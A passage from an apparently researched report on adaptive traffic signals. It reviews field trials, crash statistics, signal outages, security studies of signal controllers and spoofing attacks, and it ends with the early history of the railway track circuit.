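A later evaluation compared traffic at 23 Pittsburgh junctions with Surtrac on and off, a cleaner test because the road and equipment stayed the same. The Carnegie Mellon team helped to collect the data. With Surtrac on, drivers stopped significantly less often and journey times were more predictable. But travel times improved only for westbound traffic in the morning and evening peaks, and speeds on one of the two main streets fell significantly at midday. Surtrac still improved traffic overall, but less consistently than in the pilot.

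*Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes problems the developers found in daily use. Cameras miscounted vehicles in heavy traffic, and cars entered from side streets between detectors. Overestimating a queue wastes a few seconds of green, but underestimating it is worse because the cars left behind are missing from the next calculation too, and the queue can grow back to the previous junction.

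Buses caused a different problem because one bus stop was right at the stop line, so a bus picking up passengers could block a lane through much of its green. The team had Surtrac treat a lane as blocked if a queue was waiting and nothing moved for 12 seconds, which made it more likely to give the green to another road. In simulation, this helped both cars and buses when buses stopped for 40 seconds. When they stopped for only 20 seconds, the buses took longer, presumably because some were ready to leave just after the lights changed.

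A bridge closure from March to October 2013 also gave the pilot network an unplanned test. Daily traffic through the central junction rose by 19%, and one movement grew by 48%. Surtrac kept running and adapted to the new pattern. Xie and colleagues suspected that the old plans would have performed badly, but they could not measure this.

### When adaptive control does worse

Adaptive control can also perform worse than decent coordinated signal plans. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues (2019) studied SynchroGreen, a commercial system, at five junctions in Champaign, Illinois. They compared its performance in April 2017, after the vendor had tuned it, with that of the coordinated plans used in February and March. Based on delay, queues and traffic volume, they judged that performance worsened on 63% of the 56 lane groups analysed, stayed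 the same on 32% and improved on 5%. More lane groups had a fall in traffic than a rise, so extra demand can't explain the overall result.

The researchers found likely causes for 20 of the 35 lane groups that got worse, such as miscounted vehicles, changed green times and platoons that arrived at the wrong moment. They found no reasonable explanation for the other 15. The study covers only one short corridor and a few days of video, but it suggests that a system does not necessarily perform well just because it responds to traffic.

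Surveys of cities that use adaptive signals don't settle whether the signals help. A 2010 review and survey by Stevanovic found shorter delays in 37% of cases and shorter queues in 23%, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021). The remaining cases could include cities that saw no benefit and cities that never measured it. A 2012 survey of 62 agencies found an average cost of $28,725 per junction, excluding extreme values.

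The Federal Highway Administration used that cost to calculate that benefits would be 25 times the costs even if crashes didn't fall. But it assumed that average delay would drop from 45 seconds per vehicle to 28, a 38% cut, which is about three times what SCOOT achieved against fresh plans.

### Counting crashes

Researchers usually express the effect of a road change on safety as a crash modification factor, which is the ratio of crashes expected with the change to crashes expected without it. A factor of 0.87 means 13% fewer crashes, and 1.08 means 8% more.

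Judging whether new signals reduce crashes requires an estimate of how many crashes would have happened without them. A junction that averages ten crashes a year over the long run might have 14 in a bad year. If the city responds by installing new signals and the count returns to ten the next year, crashes appear to have fallen by 29% even though the signals did nothing. This is called regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. It misleads people most when they choose sites because of their recent crash record. One study in Zagreb reported 35% fewer crashes after an upgrade to simple adaptive control, but it used a single junction and a single year of before-and-after data.

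A common correction is the empirical Bayes method. Researchers use similar, untreated junctions to build a model that predicts crashes from traffic and layout, and take a weighted average of the prediction and the treated junction's crash count. If the model predicts nine crashes for the junction above and gets 60% of the weight, the expected number is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 14 = 11. The fall to ten is then only 9%. Comparison sites also help account for changes that affect a whole area, such as new cars, new laws or a recession.

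The Federal Highway Administration's researchers had a good comparison group only in Florida. They compared 45 junctions with adaptive signals to 42 that received them in 2017, after the crash data ended. Agencies had already picked those 42 for adaptive control, so they were probably similar to the first 45. In Texas and Virginia, the researchers could use only trends over time at the junctions with adaptive signals.

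*Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) used the empirical Bayes method to estimate how adaptive signals changed the number of crashes in Pennsylvania. The study covered 342 junctions with adaptive signals, according to the National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026). The table gives the estimated change in crashes in each state. In an angle crash, one vehicle hits the side of another. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 90% level or higher.

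| State | Adaptive junctions | Comparison or reference sites | All crashes | Fatal and injury | Angle | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 45 | Yes | +4% | +3% | +24% | −6% |
| Texas | 25 | No | 0% | +10% | +3% | −44%* |
| Virginia | 68 | No | −13%* | −36%* | −40%* | +2% |
| Pennsylvania | 342 | Yes | +8% | −0.5% | +14% | −1% |

All the clear improvements come from the two states without comparison sites. They may still be real, since Florida's results are consistent with anything from an 8% fall in total crashes to a 17% rise, and Virginia's signals may have suited its roads better. But this evidence is too weak for a city to plan on a 36% cut in injuries.

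Virginia's result also differs between analyses. Ma and colleagues applied empirical Bayes to crash data from 47 junctions there, covering the same years, 2006 to 2013. They too found fewer crashes overall, by 17%, but no significant change in fatal and injury crashes. Most of the reduction was in crashes that only damaged property, for which the Federal Highway Administration's researchers found no improvement.

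Studies in Pennsylvania disagree about whether adaptive signals reduce crashes. In 2016 Khattak used empirical Bayes and reported 34% fewer crashes at 41 junctions with Surtrac or a rival system, InSync. Tang and colleagues found no such benefit in a much larger sample. They describe their results as not statistically significant, but according to the National Academies review, every factor that did reach significance indicated more crashes. The evidence suggests that adaptive control has no large, dependable effect on crashes in either direction, and that its effect probably varies with the junction and the settings.

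### Phase order, skipped phases and waiting times

A conflict monitor does not control the order of the phases, which phases the optimiser skips or how long people wait. The optimiser can therefore change crash risk without ever showing conflicting greens.

SCOOT's designers let the software adjust the length of phases but not their order, partly because they thought accidents might increase if drivers couldn't predict the order at a given time of day. Surtrac's pilot also began with a fixed sequence. Xie and colleagues later let Surtrac skip minor phases to save time, including a turn phase whose traffic could also turn through gaps in oncoming traffic during a main phase. They found that the queue for this turn failed to clear in only 0.11% of cycles, but they did not report the effect on crashes.

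Evidence from ordinary signals suggests that crashes are worth studying. At five junctions in North Carolina, drivers could at first turn left only during a phase reserved for them. Engineers kept that phase but also let drivers turn at other times through gaps in oncoming traffic, on a flashing yellow arrow. Crashes between turning and oncoming vehicles rose to 3.7 times the expected number, according to a study cited in the National Academies review, though five junctions are too few for a precise estimate. Both arrangements are legal and a conflict monitor can be set to accept either, so legal rules and monitors may not prevent such an increase.

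Skipping a phase can also make a junction safer. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, found that a disproportionate share of night-time conflicts and red-light running in Doha occurred when straight-ahead traffic from opposite directions had green at the same time. They programmed SCATS to skip that phase when traffic was light and give each direction its own green. Where needed, they added three to four seconds of red on all approaches between greens. Their programme covered 133 junctions, of which 16 proved unsuitable.

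The number of vehicles entering on red per 1,000 cycles fell by about 18% at treated junctions and stayed broadly unchanged at comparison sites. Conflicts (near misses identified on video) fell by 15–20%, and average delay rose by 3–5%. The comparison sites make this stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after study, but Nader Nezhad and Mohammed did not measure the effect on crashes. They also changed several things at once, so the longer all-red period may account for much of the improvement.

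Waiting times matter because some drivers run the light when they don't get enough green. At one Indiana junction, raising a side street's share of the cycle from 20% to 24% cut daily red-light running by about 34%, according to another study in the National Academies review. An optimiser that gave those four percentage points back to the main road might reduce total delay but make the junction more dangerous.

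Pedestrians are especially likely to be kept waiting, because minimizing total delay nearly always favors vehicles. At one Pittsburgh junction, about 1,800 vehicles an hour competed with around ten presses of the pedestrian button, and serving a press took 39 seconds away from the main road. Xie and colleagues added a rule that times the pedestrian phase to follow a passing platoon of vehicles, so that people can cross sooner with little disruption to the main flow.

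## Outages and malfunctions of signal networks

Street trials test adaptive signals while the equipment is working, so the evidence on breakdowns comes mostly from news reports, maintenance logs and crash records. When a central computer or its communications failed, the lights usually kept running on less suitable timings. Power cuts and damage at the junction were more serious because they left signals dark or flashing. Signals appear to show green to conflicting traffic only rarely, but official records are not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

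### Losing the central computer

Shortly before 4 a.m. on 19 October 2016, a faulty air conditioner set off a fire alarm at a government data centre in Hobart, Tasmania, and disrupted its power. Bushell-Embling (2016), in *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system*, reported that the failure cut SCATS off from traffic lights in the Hobart area. Ferguson, the state's minister for information technology, said staff could neither monitor the signals nor adjust them for the morning peak. Each junction ran independently on default settings until communications returned at about 10:40 a.m.

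iTnews' *Tas govt services disrupted by data centre outage* reported traffic delays in the morning peak, but neither the article nor the minister, Ferguson, quantified them or mentioned any injuries. Ferguson called this way of running the lights "completely safe", a strong claim to make on the same day. Conflict monitors and minimum greens don't depend on the central computer, so they still provided protection. But longer queues can lead to rear-end crashes, and Ferguson did not compare the morning's crashes with those on other days.

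Montgomery County, Maryland, just outside Washington, D.C., had a much longer failure in 2009. Its central signal computer crashed just before midnight on 3 November. Crews restarted it, but it crashed again by 3 a.m., and they did not reconnect all of the roughly 750 lights until 11 p.m. on 5 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). The lights stayed on but were no longer coordinated, and the Washington Times (2009) reported that the computer could not switch them to rush-hour timings.

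The result was two days of rush-hour jams on main roads such as Rockville Pike and Georgia Avenue. A spokesman for the motoring organisation AAA called it "absolute gridlock and chaos" in the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days* (2009). The county made its buses free, and crews retimed about 200 lights by hand, using reports from bus drivers and a traffic-spotting plane.

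County officials insisted that this was not a safety issue because the lights had not gone out. The press accounts mention no injuries, but two days are too short to show a moderate change in crashes. If each junction averaged four crashes a year, for example, the 750 junctions would have about 16 in two days, give or take four by chance, so even a 25% increase would be hard to detect.

Engineers traced the problem to equipment more than 25 years old that connected the computer to the signals, and replaced a part. The county's head of traffic engineering thought it wasn't worth investigating why the part had failed, because the whole system was near the end of its life. Skipping the investigation was probably a sensible way to save money, but it left the root cause unknown.

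Crews then installed backup equipment at 200 junctions so that the lights could keep time without the central computer. Dublin's SCATS controllers have a similar fallback, called Flexilink. Much of the gridlock in Montgomery County may therefore have come from the lack of a good fallback plan rather than the crash. Signals at about 750 junctions failed again in June 2010, and officials blamed a leaking air conditioner, according to NBC Washington's *Air Conditioner the Culprit in Traffic Signal Meltdown* (2010). The county replaced the computer in 2012. In the new system, controllers at the junctions share the work with the centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *MontCo finishes replacing outdated traffic lights*.

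### Losing the link

A communications fault in the same county in June 2026 had much milder effects. A break in a fibre-optic connection cut off the live view of about 450 signals, and Montgomery County's *Montgomery Update* (2026) warned that the outage might last a few days. The signals kept to their schedules. The county expected no effect on the public and reported no injuries, though the fault was still ongoing at the time.

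The county lost its usual way of learning that a signal had failed. Thunderstorms were possible that evening, so it asked residents to phone the police if they saw a signal out. A storm does more harm when the monitoring link is already down, because a dark signal stays dark until someone reports it and a crew arrives.

Officials can differ on how much an outage will affect drivers. A telecoms outage in Whangārei, New Zealand, cut most of the city's signals off from SCATS. A manager at the Northland Transport Alliance told the Northern Advocate that people should notice nothing more than slightly slower phasing. But the same organisation told drivers to take extra care and expect congestion, in a statement that a councillor posted on Facebook.

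### Faults that arrive from the centre

Fallback plans protect a junction when it loses contact with the centre, but they offer less protection against a bad command or faulty update that arrives over a working link. New York City regularly upgrades its signal software on weekend nights. When one upgrade was interrupted at about 5 a.m. on a Saturday, some signals went dark and others flashed red, according to CBS News' *Software Glitch Causes Traffic Light Trouble Across New York City*. The problem affected about 600 junctions, or 5% of the city's signals.

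A fault in the remote-control system for Hobart's Tasman Bridge held the traffic lights at red and closed the bridge by mistake for about 15 minutes, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Tasman Bridge traffic light glitch disrupts Hobart commuters*. Red was the safe outcome, but it blocked traffic between the two sides of the city until technicians stepped in.

In Cobb County, Georgia, about 110 signals malfunctioned shortly after 11 a.m. on a weekday, and staff had to reset them by hand, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That was about a fifth of the county's signals. *Statistical Analysis of Crashes Occurring at Intersections in Malfunction Flash* (Watson, 2008) cites a survey of Georgia's traffic agencies that found a median of 0.05 reported outages per signal per month. At that rate, Cobb's roughly 550 signals would have about one outage a day in total, so the 110 simultaneous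 failures almost certainly shared a cause. A city that runs the same program at hundreds of junctions risks this kind of failure whether engineers wrote the decision procedure or a computer learned it.

### Power and equipment at the junction

Without power or a backup battery, a junction goes dark and can't even flash. During a storm in Austin, Texas, about 40% of the city's signals lost power or communications, and 118 were dark at the worst point, according to the Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023). The Greek news site Enikos reported in *Αττική* (2026) that a widespread voltage drop on 2 September 2026 put out signals in several parts of greater Athens, including on two major avenues. Batteries can keep a junction running through a short power cut, but Montgomery County had installed only about 35 in the month after its 2009 failure.

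Water is another common problem. The City of New Orleans (2026) maintains more than 400 signals, many of them at or beyond the end of their useful life, and reports that some short out and start flashing during or after rain. These are right-side failures, but they happen when roads are wet and visibility may be poor.

A minor controller fault can also lead to a dark junction. *Forensic Engineering Analysis at a Traffic Signal* (Hintersteiner, 2004) describes a junction in Queens, New York, where the lights lost coordination on the evening of 22 February 2000. A contractor replaced the timing dial by 2:20 the next morning. At 5:00 a bus driver reported that the signals were out, and half an hour later two vehicles collided there.

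Hintersteiner, a forensic engineer whose report went to one driver's lawyer, argues that a prompt and proper repair of the first fault would have prevented the crash. The quality of the repair probably mattered more than its speed, because the contract allowed two hours to respond to each call. A contractor who met that deadline after the bus driver's report could still have arrived too late.

### Crashes while the lights flash

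American traffic signals switch to flashing lights as their safe state, and drivers then have to work out who goes first. In one common pattern, the main road gets flashing yellow, meaning proceed with caution, and the side road gets flashing red, meaning stop. Earlier research cited by Watson found that more than half of drivers stopped at the yellow at several junctions with this pattern.

A 1980 federal study examined San Francisco signals that the city set to flash at quiet times. Right-angle crashes rose from 0.13 to 0.40 per junction per year where the main road had flashing yellow. Junctions with flashing red on every approach had no significant change in crashes. These results support the Texas policy of using all-red flashing after a malfunction, although a malfunction can also happen in heavy traffic.

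Georgia's crash form had no field for a malfunctioning signal, so Watson searched the text of 42,729 typed police reports from 2006 for words such as "flashing" and "malfunction", then read the matches. Watson found 65 crashes in which the signal was flashing in a known pattern because of a malfunction, and nine more in which the pattern was unclear. Almost three-quarters of the 65 were right-angle collisions, whereas rear-end crashes were the most common type at Georgia's signals generally.

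Watson then compared the 74 crashes, which were 0.17% of those searched, with the share of time that signals spend flashing. If an average signal flashes for two hours a year, or 0.023% of the time, crashes during malfunctions were about seven times as common as expected.

The two-hour figure is weak because it comes from agencies' estimates of how long one repair takes. Using it as a yearly total assumes about one failure per signal per year. Watson calculates that the excess would disappear if signals flashed for an average of 14.9 hours a year. At the median rate of 0.6 outages a year, each outage would have to last about 25 hours to reach that average, which seems too long. The excess is probably real, but storms may explain some of it, since they can make signals fail and also make driving more dangerous.

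### Green in both directions

The clearest documented case of conflicting greens comes from another of Hintersteiner's investigations. Three vehicles crashed at Braddock Avenue and Gettysburg Street in Queens on 11 October 1993. Drivers from two crossing directions said they had a green light, and both accounts turned out to be believable.

Eight days earlier, a maintenance crew had found a signal pole missing from the central island. The cable through it was damaged, and the crew wrapped the bare wires in black tape, which hid their colour coding. A crew put the pole back on 10 October. During the repairs, somebody reversed the wires, which swapped the signals for the two streets at every lamp beyond the splice. The next evening, traffic on Gettysburg Street faced one green light and one red, while eastbound traffic on Braddock Avenue faced two greens. The red lamp facing northbound drivers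 on Gettysburg Street had apparently burned out, so they could see only the green.

The maintenance workers said they had checked only the lights they repaired, not the whole junction. A court found the city negligent and cleared the contractor of liability.

Hintersteiner doesn't mention a conflict monitor, and one probably wouldn't have helped, because the controller cabinet was sending a normal combination, green to one street and red to the other, and the error was further along the cable. A monitor also can't detect a signal head facing the wrong way. Crashes or strong winds occasionally turn a head so that the wrong drivers see its lights, according to Jefferson County, Colorado's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic at a signalized*.

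No agency appears to publish how often its signals show green to conflicting directions at the same time. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Works' *Traffic Signal Malfunctions That Constitute Emergency Responses* has entries for a stuck green, a turned signal head, and a red and green showing together, but none for conflicting greens, so staff would have to record that fault under another heading.

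Court cases can also miss real conflicting greens. Advocate Magazine's *To stop or to go?* describes a case in which a junction's phase diagram and conflict monitor were evidence that two drivers could not both have had green. This is usually a good argument, but it depends on the wiring beyond the cabinet being correct and the signal heads pointing the right way. The Queens crash would have looked impossible by the same reasoning. Conflicting greens are probably very rare, given how many junctions are in operation, but a driver who reports one may not be believed.

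### Detectors that fail quietly

Detector failures are usually less dramatic. In Victoria, Australia, a damaged detector or pedestrian button calls its phase as if somebody were waiting, so nobody gets stuck, according to Transport Victoria's *FAQs and further reading*. This wastes time when nobody is there. If an empty side street gets a 7-second minimum green and 5 seconds of clearance in every 90-second cycle, the junction loses 8 minutes of each hour. Monitoring software flags the fault for repair.

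This works when the equipment can identify a broken detector. But cameras and radar can also fail by continuing to report plausible but wrong counts. When Surtrac's cameras miscounted vehicles in Pittsburgh, there was no outage, and a record based on equipment alarms would have shown a working junction.

Outage reports rarely mention camera or radar detection, so they give no useful failure rate for it. This is a serious gap because many camera systems recognise vehicles with software trained on data. Some rule-based controllers already take input from these learned components, but the available records don't show how often that input is wrong.

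### Measuring availability

Road agencies in Australia and New Zealand have gone further than most in measuring how well signals work. Austroads' *ITS Performance and Benchmarking* (2016), from the association of those agencies, sets out a five-step method based on one already in use in Victoria:

1. Collect the alarms that SCATS and other systems record.
2. Use the major alarms to estimate availability, the percentage of time that equipment is not in a failed state.
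3. Estimate what the failures cost the community.
4. Report the results in a consistent form.
5. Set benchmarks for acceptable and good performance.

*Evaluation of traffic signal performance and signal failure impact* (Han, Karl and colleagues, 2016) used four kinds of major alarm to identify failures of SCATS signals in seven jurisdictions. It estimated that signal failures in 2013 cost the community AU$268 million in congestion and reduced safety. This modelled figure depends on the delay and crash costs assigned to each kind of fault, and it excludes faults that don't raise one of the four alarms.

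A signal's availability depends on how often it fails and how long repairs take. At Georgia's median rate, a signal has one reported outage every 20 months. It is available 99.99% of the time if each outage lasts two hours, but only about 99.8% if each lasts a full day.

Those figures are close to some official targets. Highways England, which ran England's main roads, set average availability targets of 99.99%, 99.9% and 97.5% for three categories of fault, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Applying Transportation Asset Management to Traffic Signals*. Over a year, these would allow about 53 minutes, 9 hours and 9 days of downtime. The targets also cover roadside technology other than signals.

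Many agencies would struggle to produce comparable results. *Developing consistent condition and performance data for intelligent transport systems* reports that case studies found existing data for only seven of the 12 core indicators Austroads later drew up for roadside technology. In Simi Valley, California, the first alert of a failed signal is often a driver's phone call, according to simi.clair.id's *Inside the 10-year plan to fix the 30-year-old tech*. A city that relies on such calls will miss some faults and won't know when others began.

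### Ageing equipment

Simi Valley's council voted in March 2026 to speed up repairs after an assessment of all 121 of the city's signals found some controllers around 30 years old. Connecticut classed 708 of its 2,777 state-owned signals as in poor condition solely because they were at least 26 years old, so this figure doesn't show whether old signals fail more often.

British suppliers are making a similar case. *Stuck on Red*, a 2026 campaign by the transport technology trade body ITS UK, calls for a government fund to replace obsolete signal equipment. It argues that old equipment costs more to run, is more exposed to cyberattacks and holds back smarter traffic management. Its backers include the signal companies Swarco and Yunex, and TRL, whose software arm sells SCOOT. They may be right, but they would benefit from the spending, so a city should ask for independent evidence.

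The campaign maps the share of controllers that are obsolete but gives no failure rates for old and new ones. A controller can be obsolete because its maker no longer supplies parts, even if it still works well. The lack of support makes failures harder to repair. Montgomery County, for example, had to track down a retired contractor to help diagnose its computer. Replacement also brings risks, since newer systems depend more on software updates like the one that shut off signals at junctions in New York.

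## Security tests of traffic signals and real intrusions

Intruders can choose when a signal fails and make it fail again, so records of accidental outages are a poor guide to what an attack could do. A University of Michigan team took control of working traffic lights with the owner's permission, but much of the other research used simulators or test computers. The real intrusions described below were cruder, and none misled an optimiser.

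### A permitted break-in in Michigan

In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues published what they called the first public security evaluation of a traffic signal system in use. A Michigan road agency with just under a hundred signals gave them access to its network and equipment but asked not to be named. With its cooperation, they tried their attacks at a real junction.

The weaknesses were basic. The wireless links between junctions had no encryption, the devices still had their factory passwords, and the controllers ran old software with a known flaw. Anyone who got into the network at one point could send commands to every junction on it. The team was able to change the lights on command.

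The conflict monitor limited what an intruder could do. Its table of permitted light combinations was wired onto a circuit board, so nobody could edit it over the network. According to Ghena and colleagues, an attempt to show conflicting greens, or to make a yellow or red too short, would only switch the signals to flashing.

An intruder could still, for example, hold every approach at red, disrupt the coordination between junctions or give themselves a run of green lights. They could also make greens very short, because the minimum green times are settings in the controller.

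An intruder could also use the flashing as an attack by setting it off remotely. A technician had to visit the junction to reset it, so an intruder could disable signals faster than crews could restore them. Watson found in Georgia that flashing signals carry their own risk of crashes. The monitor prevented the most dangerous outcome, but an intruder could still raise the risk of crashes as well as cause delay.

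The study covered one agency, so it can't show how common these weaknesses were. Ghena and colleagues expected to find them elsewhere, partly because another researcher had found similar problems in a different company's equipment. When they told the controller's maker about the flaws, the company replied that it had built the product to the industry's usual standard, which did not cover security.

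### What controller software does without a monitor

*A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (Gao and Liu, 2026) tested the software of three controllers without the monitor in the roadside cabinet. Engineers wrote the rules in all three. One came from a project that has run street trials in Helsinki; another, SCOPE, had controlled a junction in Orlando, Florida; and the third, openTLC, was an open-source program.

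The tests revealed 17 flaws. An outsider on the network could trigger four of them in the tested set-ups, and someone with permission to send detector data could trigger another four. Seven could occur without an attacker. When the Helsinki software started up, it could make 17 phase changes in eight seconds and show conflicting greens during them. In openTLC, the table of conflicts lacked three pairs of crossing movements, and the software gave green to both movements in each pair at the same time.

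SCOPE runs a second controller, written in a different programming language, to check the first. When Gao and Liu shut down the second, the first stayed green and continued to mark its status as valid. Using different languages is meant to keep one mistake from affecting both controllers, but here the mistake was in the connection between them.

A real conflict monitor would probably have caught the conflicting greens, provided its own table was correct. It might not have caught another flaw in SCOPE, which let an outsider cut the pedestrian crossing time from 10 seconds to 5. The monitor in the Michigan study checked for conflicts and for short yellows and reds, but Ghena and colleagues do not mention pedestrian times among its checks.

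These results show that software can break a rule its engineers wrote down, though they don't show how many flaws SCOOT or SCATS has. The advantage of written software is that someone can find the mistake. One Helsinki flaw, for example, came from a line that looked up the clearance time between two movements in the wrong order. Gao and Liu corrected that line and retested, and they repaired nearly all the other flaws in a similar way.

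### Łódź and the talking crosswalks

In January 2008 a 14-year-old boy in the Polish city of Łódź used a homemade remote control to switch tram tracks. Reports disagree about the damage. Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008) reports four derailments, but also quotes a police statement in which the boy admitted switching tracks three times and derailing one tram. According to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*, one tram went left when its driver tried to turn right. Its rear car derailed and hit a passing tram, and another derailment injured 12 passengers.

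The track switches acted directly on the boy's commands, so he did not need to deceive any software about traffic. On main-line railways, interlocking normally holds a switch in place while a train is on it, which keeps the rear of the train from taking a different track from the front. Łódź is the only case in this section with reported injuries, and it involved the simplest kind of control.

The California intrusion was more of a prank. On 12 April 2025, pedestrians who pressed crosswalk buttons in Menlo Park, Redwood City and Palo Alto heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead of the usual crossing instructions. Something similar apparently happened in Seattle a few days later, according to Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025).

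Emails from California's transport department, Caltrans, later showed that the hack was possible because the department had never changed the manufacturer's passwords, as Hernandez reported in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*. SFist's *Now We Know How Hackers Reprogrammed Peninsula Crosswalks* (2025) called the hack "amazingly simple". The Michigan team had warned about unchanged default passwords 11 years earlier. The emails may not explain every case, because the only affected buttons Caltrans ran were in Menlo Park, according to the Mountain View Voice.

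The intruders replaced sound files, which a conflict monitor doesn't check. A false "walk" message could therefore have endangered a blind pedestrian even while every light was correct. The buttons in all three cities lost their audio while officials dealt with the problem, which left people who relied on the spoken instructions without them. Caltrans and Redwood City say they have since fixed the flaw.

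### False data from a single car

An attacker may be able to manipulate a controller that relies on outside data without breaking into it. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined I-SIG, a system funded by the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed to I-SIG, which uses dynamic programming, as Surtrac does, to find the signal plan with the least total delay. I-SIG had cut delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

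The researchers simulated one car that sent false data about its own movements. Its messages still had valid digital signatures, because a signature proves who sent a message, not that its contents are true. They first tested 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a junction under I-SIG's default settings, assuming that every car was sending data. The most damaging false message raised total delay by 68.1% on average. Since delay with I-SIG is normally 73.4% of the delay without it, the attack made delay 23.4% higher than it would be without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

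A single car had so much influence over a junction that typically had more than 100 vehicles because the roadside computer was slow. To finish in time, I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, where a stage is a group of phases. Each phase therefore appeared only once in the plan, so that one green had to be long enough for every car the system expected. One false car could lengthen a green and delay all the other traffic. With a five-stage plan, the software could leave a late car for a later green.

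Chen and colleagues then simulated an hour of continuous attack at a real junction, using traffic they filmed and counted there. The table shows how much the false data increased total delay.

| Share of cars that send data | Planning two stages ahead (default) | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

Planning further ahead nearly solved the problem when every car sent data, but made it much worse when some did not. I-SIG estimates the missing cars from those that do send data, so one false report can distort the estimate for many others. Left-turn queues then spilled out of their lanes and blocked whole approaches. In one run, 22% of the drivers who arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. Partial coverage could last for decades. The researchers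 cite an estimate that it will take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the equipment.

The false data could change only the length and order of the greens. Hardware still enforced the minimum and maximum green times, and each green still ended with a yellow and a clearance red, so a conflict monitor would have found no fault. But the simulated attacker had big advantages, including detailed knowledge of the algorithm and an hour in which nobody intervened.

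Chen and colleagues recommended checking cars' messages against sensors that the city controls, such as the loops already under many roads. Shen, Wan and colleagues later explored this kind of defence in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Such checks should make spoofing harder, because an attacker would have to falsify both sources so that they match.

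### Are learned controllers easier to mislead?

I-SIG's optimiser is rule-based, so a controller can be vulnerable to false data without using learning. To find out whether learning increases that vulnerability, researchers would need to run the same deliberate attack on a learned controller and a rule-based adaptive one. None of the studies here did that, although some compared how well the two kinds performed with faulty sensors.

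Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacked a controller trained by reinforcement learning at a simulated junction in Cologne. The average wait at the junction was normally 5.3 seconds. Exaggerating the queue on one approach raised it to 15.4 seconds, and a larger exaggeration raised it to 27.2 seconds. The controller gave that approach more green time, so drivers on the other three waited longer.

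An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always exaggerated as much as possible did about as much damage as one with full access to its neural network. Saleh and colleagues therefore blame the reporting channel rather than the learned policy. That seems right, since a written rule that favours long queues would probably be misled by the same false reports. Even under attack, the controller still outperformed a fixed-time plan, which ignores reports and produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction.

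Tests with random sensor errors compare rule-based and learned control more directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated traffic in Jinan and Hangzhou under two learned controllers, CoLight and MPLight, and under MaxPressure, a written rule that gives green to the traffic with the longest queue relative to the queue on the road ahead. With random errors in the sensor readings, MaxPressure gave shorter journeys than the learned controllers in 38 of 40 comparisons. With half the sensors missing, it gave the longest journeys in all five sets of traffic data. The table shows average journey times for one set from Jinan.

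| Controller | Kind | Large random errors | Half the sensors missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | Written, uses no sensors | 428 seconds | 428 seconds |
| MaxPressure | Written, adaptive | 321 seconds | 1,060 seconds |
| CoLight | Learned | 497 seconds | 699 seconds |
| MPLight | Learned | 435 seconds | 1,046 seconds |

MaxPressure probably did so badly because a missing sensor read as zero, which made a full road look empty. A precaution like Victoria's, where a damaged detector calls its phase, might have changed the result, so the last column may have more to do with how each system handles missing data than with whether it learned its decision procedure. Li and colleagues also tested errors designed to confuse a particular controller, but only on the learned ones.

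Training also affects how well a learned controller handles sensor noise. In *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark that tests controllers in conditions that differ from those in training, a learned controller's extra journey time at one junction grew from about 14 seconds to 48 as sensor noise increased, while MaxPressure's stayed between 6 and 12. When researchers trained the learned controller under deliberately varied conditions, its extra journey time stayed between 16 and 20 seconds. The evidence so far suggests that learned controllers are often more sensitive to random errors, but none of these studies showed that they are easier to deceive on purpose.

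Learned models can also help defend traffic signals. Li and colleagues built one that estimates the correct sensor readings before they reach the controller. With half the sensors missing, it cut the average journey under MaxPressure from 783 seconds to 350 in one Hangzhou data set. In a Jinan data set, the average fell only from 1,210 seconds to 912, more than twice as long as under a fixed-time plan. The model also relies on a separate system to detect wrong readings, so plausible false readings could reach the controller unchanged.

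## How automatic train control keeps trains apart

A fast train may need more distance to stop than its driver can see, so a railway has to check that the track ahead is empty. Many railways do this with an electric current in the rails. Automatic train control uses the result to set a speed limit and brakes any train that exceeds it.

### The track circuit

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. As a train entered a section of track, its wheels pressed a lever that closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever at the far end opened the circuit and cleared the signal.

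The railway was satisfied, but Robinson found three ways the signal could show "all clear" with a train on the section, according to the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922). If a train broke in two, the front part would clear the signal as it left, while the rear part was still on the track. A train that came in from a siding or from the far end would not press the first lever. And if a wire broke or the battery ran down, the signal would stay clear even with a train on the track.

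In the system Robinson patented in 1872, current indicates that a section of track is empty, and loss of current indicates that it is occupied. A battery feeds the two rails at one end of an insulated section, and a relay, an electrically operated switch, connects them at the other. While current reaches the relay, the signal stays clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles short-circuit the current, so the relay switches off and a counterweight pulls the signal to danger. A flat battery or a broken wire has the same effect. If a train breaks apart, the rear part keeps the signal at danger as long as one axle remains on the section.

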